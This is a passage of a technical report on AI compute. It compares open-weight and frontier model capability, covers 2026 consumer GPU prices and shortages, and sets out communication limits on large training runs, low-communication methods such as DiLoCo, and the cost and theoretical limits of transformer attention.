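Newer data suggest that the lag has not shrunk. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scored 145. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April 2025, so the smaller model was at least ten months behind. This estimate of the lag is very uncertain because the 90% interval for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151.

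#### Open models of any size

Open-weight models that are too large for a home computer come closer to the frontier. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

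This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025. On average, open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

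#### Private benchmarks

These lags were measured mostly on public benchmarks, whose questions developers can find and train for. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. In 2026, open models trailed closed models by about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of the difference may arise because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes makes the answers worse.

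Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number does not show where open and closed models differ. He finds open models very far behind on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, but unexpectedly strong on many other benchmarks. In his experience, they also handle long texts less well, so users have to restart an agent's session more often. Lambert expects open models to struggle as closed labs move into accounting, law and health care, where training data are harder to get than public code.

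Another reason to think the true gap is larger is that the leading labs don't release all their best models. A four-month lag behind their released models could mean a longer lag behind the ones they use internally.

### The best models for one card in late 2026

In August 2026, the strongest small open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model. Artificial Analysis ranked it first among 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters (*Qwen3.8 27B*). A 24 GB card is enough to run it in 4-bit form and a 32 GB card is comfortable, according to Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026).

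The model generated 160 million tokens to complete the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, while the median model of its class generated 43 million. An RTX 5090 can run the model at about 120 tokens per second at most, so generating the answers one at a time would take over two weeks. A company can finish sooner by running the tests in parallel on many chips.

On December 4, 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports these scores on a newer and harder version of the Artificial Analysis index:

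| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air, 124 billion parameters | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 |

No other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters scores as high. In Alibaba's own results for 12 benchmarks, the new model beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 and the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6. It came out less than four months after Qwen3.8-27B.

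The new model also suits the card better. Its active parameters take up about 1.6 GB at 4 bits, so the card could generate more than 1,000 tokens per second if memory bandwidth were the only limit. Other delays limit the speed instead. RigBase lists 164 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s, which date from 2020 and still had NVLink.

Despite the "35B" in its name, the model published by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, has 57 billion parameters in total. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) explains that about 20 billion belong to a table of n-gram embeddings and 2 billion to a part that predicts several tokens at once. An n-gram is a short sequence of tokens, and the model looks up a few rows of the table for each one. Because it reads so little of the table at a time, the table doesn't need fast memory, and the computer in RigBase's record reads it from disk. The remaining 35 billion parameters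 fit into about 18 GB. Designers have therefore found a way to add parameters that take up almost no graphics memory.

### Prices and supply

When Epoch AI published its comparison in 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. In autumn 2026, sellers asked for several times the launch price:

| Date in 2026 | Asking price | Where |
|---|---|---|
| about September 1 | at least $5,000 | United States |
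| September 11 | over €5,200 | cheapest offer in Germany |
| September 16 | up to $9,659 | third-party sellers, United States |
| October 10 | $8,045 to over $9,000 | four models at Best Buy |
| October 17 | $8,500 | Amazon |

The figures come, in order, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026), TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000*, Lilly's *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. They are asking prices for the few cards left, and buyers may have paid less.

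Cheaper models also rose in price. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries, found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. The entry-level RTX 5050 cost an average of 41% more than its list price.

At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 offered about eight times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H100 did at its 2023 price, but at the autumn price of $8,500 it offers only about twice as much. Someone who generates 100 tokens per second for two hours a day would produce about 790 million tokens in three years. The card would cost $2.50 per million tokens at the launch price and almost $11 at the autumn price, excluding electricity.

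#### The delayed Super cards

NVIDIA was expected to release "Super" versions of its cards with more memory. Each GDDR7 chip uses 32 connections, so a card with 256 connections has eight chips. That card has 16 GB of memory with the current 2 GB chips and would have 24 GB with newer 3 GB chips, without changing the processor. The same change would take a card like the RTX 5090 from 32 to 48 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model.

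Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* relays a VideoCardz report that NVIDIA has put the RTX 50 Super cards on hold because a 3 GB memory chip costs two to three times as much as a 2 GB one. The report relies on one unnamed source, who said a manufacturer already had finished cards. The report would fit the wider memory shortage, since the companies that make GDDR7 also make HBM and ordinary memory. The rumored range has no new version of the RTX 5090, and its cards have at most 24 GB of memory.

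#### The reported production halt

In October 2026, two well-known leakers on X claimed, without offering proof, that NVIDIA was ending supply of the RTX 5090. They said the company would reserve the card's GB202 processor for its more profitable RTX Pro workstation cards.

Jeff Fisher, who runs NVIDIA's GeForce business, denied a few days later at an event in Taipei that the RTX 5090 had been discontinued. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reports him saying that supply was somewhat constrained but that NVIDIA would keep shipping the card. His remarks reached the English-language press through Taiwanese websites, and NVIDIA had not answered requests from Tom's Hardware and others for an official comment. The card was also missing from NVIDIA's online store. Olšan, in *Je GeForce RTX 5090 mrtvá, nebo ne?*, points out that Fisher may have meant only the card's processor,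 which NVIDIA also uses in other products.

The shortage is well established from the listings and Fisher's words, but the halt remains a rumor that NVIDIA has denied. The difference matters little to buyers as long as so few cards reach the shops.

### Whether these limits slow the frontier

Consumer cards play almost no part in training frontier models, so a shortage of them doesn't directly slow the leading companies. AI demand affects the supply of consumer cards more than the reverse, because memory makers and NVIDIA have moved production to data-center products. Micron, for example, closed its consumer brand Crucial to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

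Higher prices for consumer cards could indirectly slow progress on larger models. Students and independent researchers test ideas on consumer cards, and some of those ideas end up in larger models. If a card costs $8,500 instead of $2,000, fewer people can do this work. It is hard to say how much that matters, since researchers can also rent data-center GPUs by the hour.

The effect on access is clearer, but it depends more on price than on what a card can run. The largest memory on a GeForce card grew only from 24 GB in 2020 to 32 GB in 2025. Meanwhile, models of about the same size became much better. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% a year later. Someone who already owns a suitable card gets these improvements for free.

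Those gains depend on data centers, though, because developers train even small models there and often use larger models to teach them. If frontier progress slowed, single-card models would probably keep improving for a while as they caught up, and then slow down too.

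## How communication between chips limits training runs

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs, its first run of that size. As a company adds GPUs to a run, each one does less arithmetic, but the amount of data it exchanges with the others shrinks more slowly. At some size, the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic.

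### Four ways to divide the work

A training run processes text in batches and adjusts the parameters after each batch, which completes one step. Developers can divide a step among GPUs in four ways, and they usually combine several.

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Before the parameters change, the groups have to add up their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change.
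- **Tensor parallelism** cuts each matrix into blocks, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its tokens' lists of numbers on to the next.
- **Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's list travels to the GPUs that hold its experts.

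As an example, take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, trained in batches of 4 million tokens on 4,096 H100s. The developer makes 64 copies of the model, divides each copy into 8 groups of layers and cuts every matrix into 8 blocks. Developers of the Falcon-180B model divided their run the same way. With 16-bit numbers, each GPU receives the following amounts:

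| Method | When GPUs exchange data | Data received per GPU and step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | once per step | 4 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | several times per layer | 72 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | between groups of layers | 0.2 GB |

The arithmetic for one step takes about a second if each GPU does 400 trillion FLOP/s. Receiving 72 GB takes 0.16 seconds over the links inside a server, but 1.4 seconds over the 50 GB/s network between servers. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack and use the slower network for the other methods.

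Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave GPUs idle, because the last layers have nothing to do until the first have finished. If the whole batch moved through 8 groups of layers together, each GPU would be idle seven eighths of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into pieces that follow one another. With p groups of layers and m pieces, the idle share is:

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

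With 32 pieces, idle time falls to 18%. A newer schedule fills all of the idle time with parts of the backward pass that no other GPU is waiting for. This requires at least 2p − 1 pieces, or 15 in this example.

### Why a training run has a minimum duration

In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could get with unlimited GPUs. More GPUs can't help with work that has to happen in order. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each training step has to start from the parameters the previous step produced.

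Each matrix multiplication also takes a minimum time, no matter how small the matrices are. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured this minimum at about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 and allowed 9 microseconds in total to account for network latency.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simplified version of the calculation, which assumes 120 layers with two multiplications each, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. It also assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for getting the best model from a given amount of computation.

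time per step ≥ 120 layers × 2 multiplications × 2 directions × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 ms

steps in three months ≤ 7.9 million seconds ÷ 4.3 ms ≈ 1.8 billion

training text ≤ 1.8 billion × 4 million ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens

parameters ≤ 7.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁴

computation ≤ 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁴ × 7.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. A larger model would need more text and therefore more steps, which no number of GPUs could finish in three months. Today's runs are far from it, since a typical multiplication in training takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer than the minimum.

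### Why efficiency falls much earlier

GPUs start to wait for data in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of the size at which runs reach the latency wall. To avoid this, each server needs a large enough piece of the work. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a server with eight H100s needs a block of at least 26,400 × 26,400 numbers from each matrix, or the network will take longer than the arithmetic. The server also has to process about 590 tokens at a time, or its own memory will slow it down.

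These minimums limit how many servers can share a run. For a model with 12.6 trillion parameters, 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the limit works out as follows:

- With one layer per pipeline stage, there are 100 stages, which need about 200 pieces of text to avoid idle time.
- Each copy of the model therefore processes 200 × 590 = 118,000 tokens per step, so one batch is enough for 34 copies.
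- Each matrix divides into about 90 blocks of the minimum size.

34 × 100 × 90 ≈ 306,000 servers, or 2.4 million GPUs

In three months at full 16-bit speed, these GPUs would do 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is the amount needed to train a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter. A larger run would need more servers to finish in the same time, so each server's piece would be too small.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran a detailed simulation that searched for the best way to divide each run across GPUs. Efficiency fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once runs passed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixtures of experts. A company can still train larger models by buying more GPUs, but each will run less efficiently. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars even at good efficiency.

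### How large a batch can be

Batch size matters most in these estimates. If batches could be ten times as large with the same number of layers, both limits would rise about a hundredfold. The simple calculations keep batch size and the number of layers fixed because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the two to grow at similar rates, so their effects would cancel out.

A gradient is an estimate based on the text in one batch. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate better, so the model needs only half as many steps. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little. The batch size where this happens is called the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) defines it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps to reach a given quality.

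Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the training computation. They reasoned that the better a model already is, the more text it takes to detect what could still improve. Their formula gives about 26 million tokens for the 12.6-trillion-parameter model.

Later measurements point to larger batches. *Power Lines* cites a fit in which the critical size depends on the amount of training text, D, and hardly at all on the size of the model:

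critical batch size ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens

For the same model, this gives about 135 million tokens. When Epoch AI put a very similar fit into the simulation, efficiency began to fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. With an even steeper relationship that DeepSeek published, it began to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered rather optimistic.

Other experiments broadly agree with the fit. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly and found the same trend for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew during training, so they started with small batches and enlarged them later. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached slightly better quality than the original model with 43% fewer steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also found that the number of steps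 depends on the amount of text and hardly on model size.

In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens did almost equally well with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The fit would put the critical size at about 1.2 million tokens. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may also help. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that the newer optimizer Muon kept its advantage over the standard one, Adam, even with batches larger than the critical size.

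The original assumption was therefore probably too cautious. But the fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters, so applying it to models with trillions of parameters is a very long extrapolation.

### What newer hardware changes

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed H100s in servers of eight. They also simulated better hardware:

| Hardware | Efficiency falls at (dense models) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
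| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

NVIDIA has since made some progress towards faster links with its 72-GPU racks. If each Blackwell GPU in such a rack can still exchange only 50 GB/s with other racks, the limit under the simple formulas is about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 15 times the limit for H100 servers. Latency has hardly improved, as SemiAnalysis found for GPU memory, so newer chips have moved the latency wall much less.

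### How close the largest runs are

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. If training computation keeps growing fivefold per year, the largest runs would reach the limits in these years:

| Limit | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency falls, original assumptions (2 × 10²⁸) | 21 | 2028 |
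| Efficiency falls, 72-GPU racks (3 × 10²⁹) | 320 | 2030 |
| Efficiency falls, larger batches (3 × 10³⁰) | 3,200 | 2031 |
| Latency wall (2 × 10³¹) | 21,000 | 2032 |

In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the first limit in about three years. By its own figures, this would take closer to four years, because the largest known run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1/400 of the limit, and training compute was growing four- to fivefold per year.

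The comparison is uncertain because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate. The forum essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, the same year as in the table.

Data centers will be large enough for communication to slow training at about the same time. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs per month by the end of 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Communication is therefore unlikely to slow frontier training much before 2028, and with today's racks and larger batches it probably won't do so until some years later.

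### Why companies don't just train for longer

Both limits rise with the square of the training time, so a nine-month run could use nine times as much computation as a three-month run before reaching them. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, so a competitor who starts later can overtake it.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used this argument to put the longest worthwhile run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the estimate. Suppose a company has a fixed deadline and chips and methods together improve by a factor of g per year. The useful computation from a run of t years is then proportional to t × g⁻ᵗ, which is highest at t = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold per year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold:

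1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval for the limit on training length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it is wide mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so companies would then have to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

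The forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that past run lengths don't support this account of how developers decide. However, most of the model's upper bounds fit the data, and a researcher from Epoch AI replied that the argument still gives a convincing maximum length. A company can avoid part of the penalty by adding new chips during a run.

### Training with less communication

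Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups exchange anything. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the common starting point and average these changes:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (old parameters − new parameters of group m)

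M is the number of groups. The program uses the average as a gradient to update the shared model, with momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. Every group then continues training from the updated model.

Exchanging data every 128 steps instead of every step reduces total traffic 128-fold, but the groups' copies of the model diverge more between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tested this with a small language model on four machines. Increasing the interval from 128 to 512 steps cut traffic from 141 to 36 GB but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 33.3 to 36.0.

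A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the network never has to carry the whole model at once. The chips continue training while the data is being sent.

#### Dealing with failures

In both versions, one broken or slow group still delays the rest. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a central program that waits only for a minimum number of groups and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A group that stops can rejoin later.

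This matters because very large clusters break down constantly. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. Google simulated how much of the chips' time would go into useful work:

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, stops at each failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
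| 8 independent groups | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left failures out of their model, yet their limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP requires about 2.4 million H100s. A conventional run of that size could lose more than half of its computing time to failures. In Google's real training experiments on thousands of chips, the Decoupled DiLoCo training method produced models about as good as those from ordinary training.

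DiLoCo helps less with the latency wall, because each group still has to work through its layers and steps in order. It raises that limit only if adding groups reduces the number of steps each group needs.

#### Training over the internet

Low-communication methods also allow training runs to combine distant data centers. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that the power available to a network of US sites could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if the links between them were fast enough. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a low-communication method for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow connections.

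Home computers have much slower connections. Suppose volunteers with RTX 5090s and upload speeds of 100 megabits per second train a 1-billion-parameter model, and each card processes 65,000 tokens per step. A step takes about 4 seconds, but uploading the model's 2 GB takes 160 seconds. If the cards exchange data only every 128 steps, each one computes for more than eight minutes between uploads, so the connection is fast enough.

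Memory is the harder limit, because DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in every group and one RTX 5090 can hold the training state of only about 2 billion parameters. Volunteers could spread a 70-billion-parameter model over many homes with pipeline parallelism, but each card would have to upload about 32 KB for every token. A home internet connection could handle about 380 tokens per second, while the card could process more than 8,000.

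Training runs over the public internet have therefore mostly used data-center GPUs. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The run used 1 trillion tokens of text and about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Matching GPT-6 Astra's computation in three months would take about 1.2 million RTX 5090s, even if they lost no time to communication.

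### How reinforcement learning changes the picture

In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into writing answers to practice tasks. The GPUs that do this don't exchange gradients, so a company can spread them over many sites. They need new parameters only occasionally, and each 1,000-token answer they send back takes up a few kilobytes.

Sending out the parameters requires the most communication. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of parameters take 10 seconds to send at 50 GB/s but 11 hours over a home connection at 100 megabits per second. Smaller models are easier to distribute. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on GPUs from contributors around the world.

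Long answers create a new delay, however, because a model that writes 100 tokens per second needs 17 minutes to write an answer of 100,000 tokens. If every update had to wait for such answers, a three-month run would have time for only about 7,900 updates, no matter how many GPUs the company had. Developers can shorten the wait by updating the model before the slowest answers are finished, but some answers then come from an outdated version.

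Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits apply to pretraining, while the estimate for GPT-6 Astra covers all of its training. The larger reinforcement learning's share of that training, the further the pretraining was from the limits. That share may be growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* predicted that OpenAI would use more computation again once it had learned to scale up training after pretraining.

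## The costs and computational limits of the transformer

Some limits on AI come from the transformer itself and would remain on perfect hardware. Attention requires far more computation for long texts than for short ones. Theorists have also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation before it writes its next token.

### The two costs of full attention

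A text of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one. In each layer, attention computes a score for every pair and adds the weighted value to the result. If a token's list has d numbers, each of these two operations takes d multiplications and d additions. With L layers, reading a prompt therefore takes:

attention ≈ (n² ÷ 2) × 2 × 2d × L = 2 × L × d × n² FLOP

The model's other matrix multiplications take 2 × N × n FLOP, which grows only linearly with the sequence length n. Attention takes more FLOP than these multiplications once n exceeds N ÷ (L × d).

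During decode, the main cost of attention is rereading the KV cache, whose size in bytes is:

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × n

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. Its 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value has 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. The table shows what the model needs on a server with eight H100s running at peak speed. Meta built the model for shorter texts than the one in the last column, so that column shows what a model of the same shape would need.

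| | 8,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention arithmetic in prefill (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Other arithmetic in prefill (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Shortest time to read the prompt | 0.15 seconds | 3 minutes |
| KV cache | 2.6 GB | 328 GB |
| Shortest time per new token, one user | 5.3 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Users whose caches fit in memory | 190 | 1 |
| New tokens per second, all users | 8,000 | 57 |

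In this model, attention accounts for 7% of the prefill arithmetic at 8,000 tokens, half at about 107,000, and 90% at a million. The earlier figure of 64,000 tokens for the halfway point also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a good program skips.

The last row matters most to an operator. Each token takes only three times as long for a single user, but the server's total output falls 140-fold because a second user's cache no longer fits.

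Designers can make the cache smaller. Kimi K2.6's compressed cache would take up roughly 35 GB at a million tokens, about a tenth of Llama's. It still grows in proportion to the text unless a model uses sparse attention, which skips most comparisons, or linear attention, which replaces the cache with a summary of fixed size.

### How accuracy changes with length

Models that accept very long texts often use them poorly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It compared each model's average score over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens with its average over all lengths up to a million. The second average was 24.3% lower for the typical model, but the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. The test program cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's maximum length, so some of the largest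 drops may reflect text that the model never received.

The losses also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's average score for finding one of eight similar items in a text fell from 88 to 47 in the longer range of text lengths. About 88% of that range lies above 128,000 tokens, so the model's scores there must have averaged around 42. It still scored 98 on tasks where the text supplied examples to learn from. Huang and colleagues ran these tests before GPT-6 came out, and newer models may do better.

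Accuracy starts to fall well before a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, although one model lost none. Most models also made up more answers about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 42% of cases at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

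*General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among given options, performed worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% for texts of around 20,000 tokens. The longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder. In a more controlled test, all three models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text.

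Longer inputs reduce accuracy more at state tracking than at recalling a fact. State tracking means keeping up with something that changes repeatedly, so one missed change makes the final answer wrong. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly steady from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while state-tracking accuracy declined smoothly.

Part of the cause may be the attention formula, whose weights always add up to one. If one relevant token scores s higher than each of n others, its weight is eˢ ÷ (eˢ + n). For that token to keep half the weight, s has to rise from 9.0 at 8,000 tokens to 13.8 at a million. A model can learn to produce larger differences, and models vary widely, which suggests that design and training matter a great deal.

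### What a fixed number of layers can compute

An 80-layer model passes every token through all 80 layers in sequence, whether the question is easy or hard. Within a layer, almost all the computation runs in parallel.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a standard transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. The number of gates in these circuits grows no faster than some power of the input length, and they may include threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can do the sums, products and divisions in one transformer layer, so a fixed-depth circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024)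 extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication and sorting, but it probably excludes some simple tasks that seem to need many steps in a row. One example is tracking the order of five different cups in a line as someone repeatedly swaps pairs of them. A person can follow the swaps one at a time, but most theorists believe that threshold circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size cannot find the final order for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. The limit on transformers depends on this conjecture.

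The theorem also doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps would take 20 rounds, which could fit within 80 layers. But training may not produce such a method, and the decline in state tracking in LEAPS suggests that it often doesn't.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the restriction to parallelism. Transformers do few steps in sequence, which lets developers train them on thousands of chips at once. Any other design that scales equally well will probably have a similar limit.

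#### Written reasoning

A transformer can perform more serial steps by generating more tokens. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so an 80-layer model writing a 1,000-token answer runs 80,000 layers in sequence. To track the order of cups as they are swapped, for example, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so that each step involves only one exchange. With enough written steps, a transformer can simulate any ordinary computer program.

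Writing out the order after each swap requires more decoding. If each order takes five tokens, 1,000 swaps take 5,000 tokens. On the server in the table, one user would wait at least 26 seconds for those tokens, which would add 1.6 GB to the cache.

Theorists are trying to prove how many written tokens particular tasks require. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) does this for multiplication in idealized models, but says its results do not measure how much reasoning deployed systems need. Writing more tokens doesn't always improve performance. On LEAPS, the reasoning models Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B scored up to one standard deviation below their base models.

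### Why exact attention is hard to speed up

A prompt of n tokens contains only about n × d numbers, so a program might be able to compute attention without comparing every pair of tokens. Nobody has proved outright that this is impossible, but theorists have shown that such a program would also solve Orthogonal Vectors (OV), a problem for which decades of work have produced only slightly faster algorithms.

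The input to OV is two lists, each with n vectors of zeros and ones. The task is to decide whether some vector in one list and some vector in the other have no 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about n² steps. According to the OV conjecture, no program can solve OV in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2, even when the vectors have only some constant times log n entries.

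A simplified version of the proof turns OV into attention:

- The vectors in one list become queries and those in the other become keys. Scaling makes the score of a pair −β times the number of positions where both have a 1, so an orthogonal pair scores 0 and every other pair scores −β or less.
- An extra marker key scores −β/2 with every query. The marker has the value 1, and all other keys have the value 0.

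With 1,000 vectors in each list and β = 28, a query without an orthogonal partner gives the marker over 99.9% of the weight, so the output is almost 1. If the query has a partner, the marker gets less than a millionth of the weight and the output is almost 0. A program that computed attention, even approximately, in much less than n² time would therefore disprove the OV conjecture.

Most published versions start from satisfiability instead. In k-SAT, the input is a list of clauses, each with at most k variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the n variables satisfies every clause. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), no program does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments when k is large.

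k-SAT becomes OV if we split the variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible choices, and each choice becomes a vector with one position per clause, containing a 1 if the choice leaves that clause unsatisfied. Two orthogonal vectors together satisfy every clause. A program that solved OV on N vectors in N^1.9 steps would thus solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out. Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, obtained lower bounds for attention by this route, through OV and the related problem of finding the key with the highest score.

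#### Approximate answers and prepared caches

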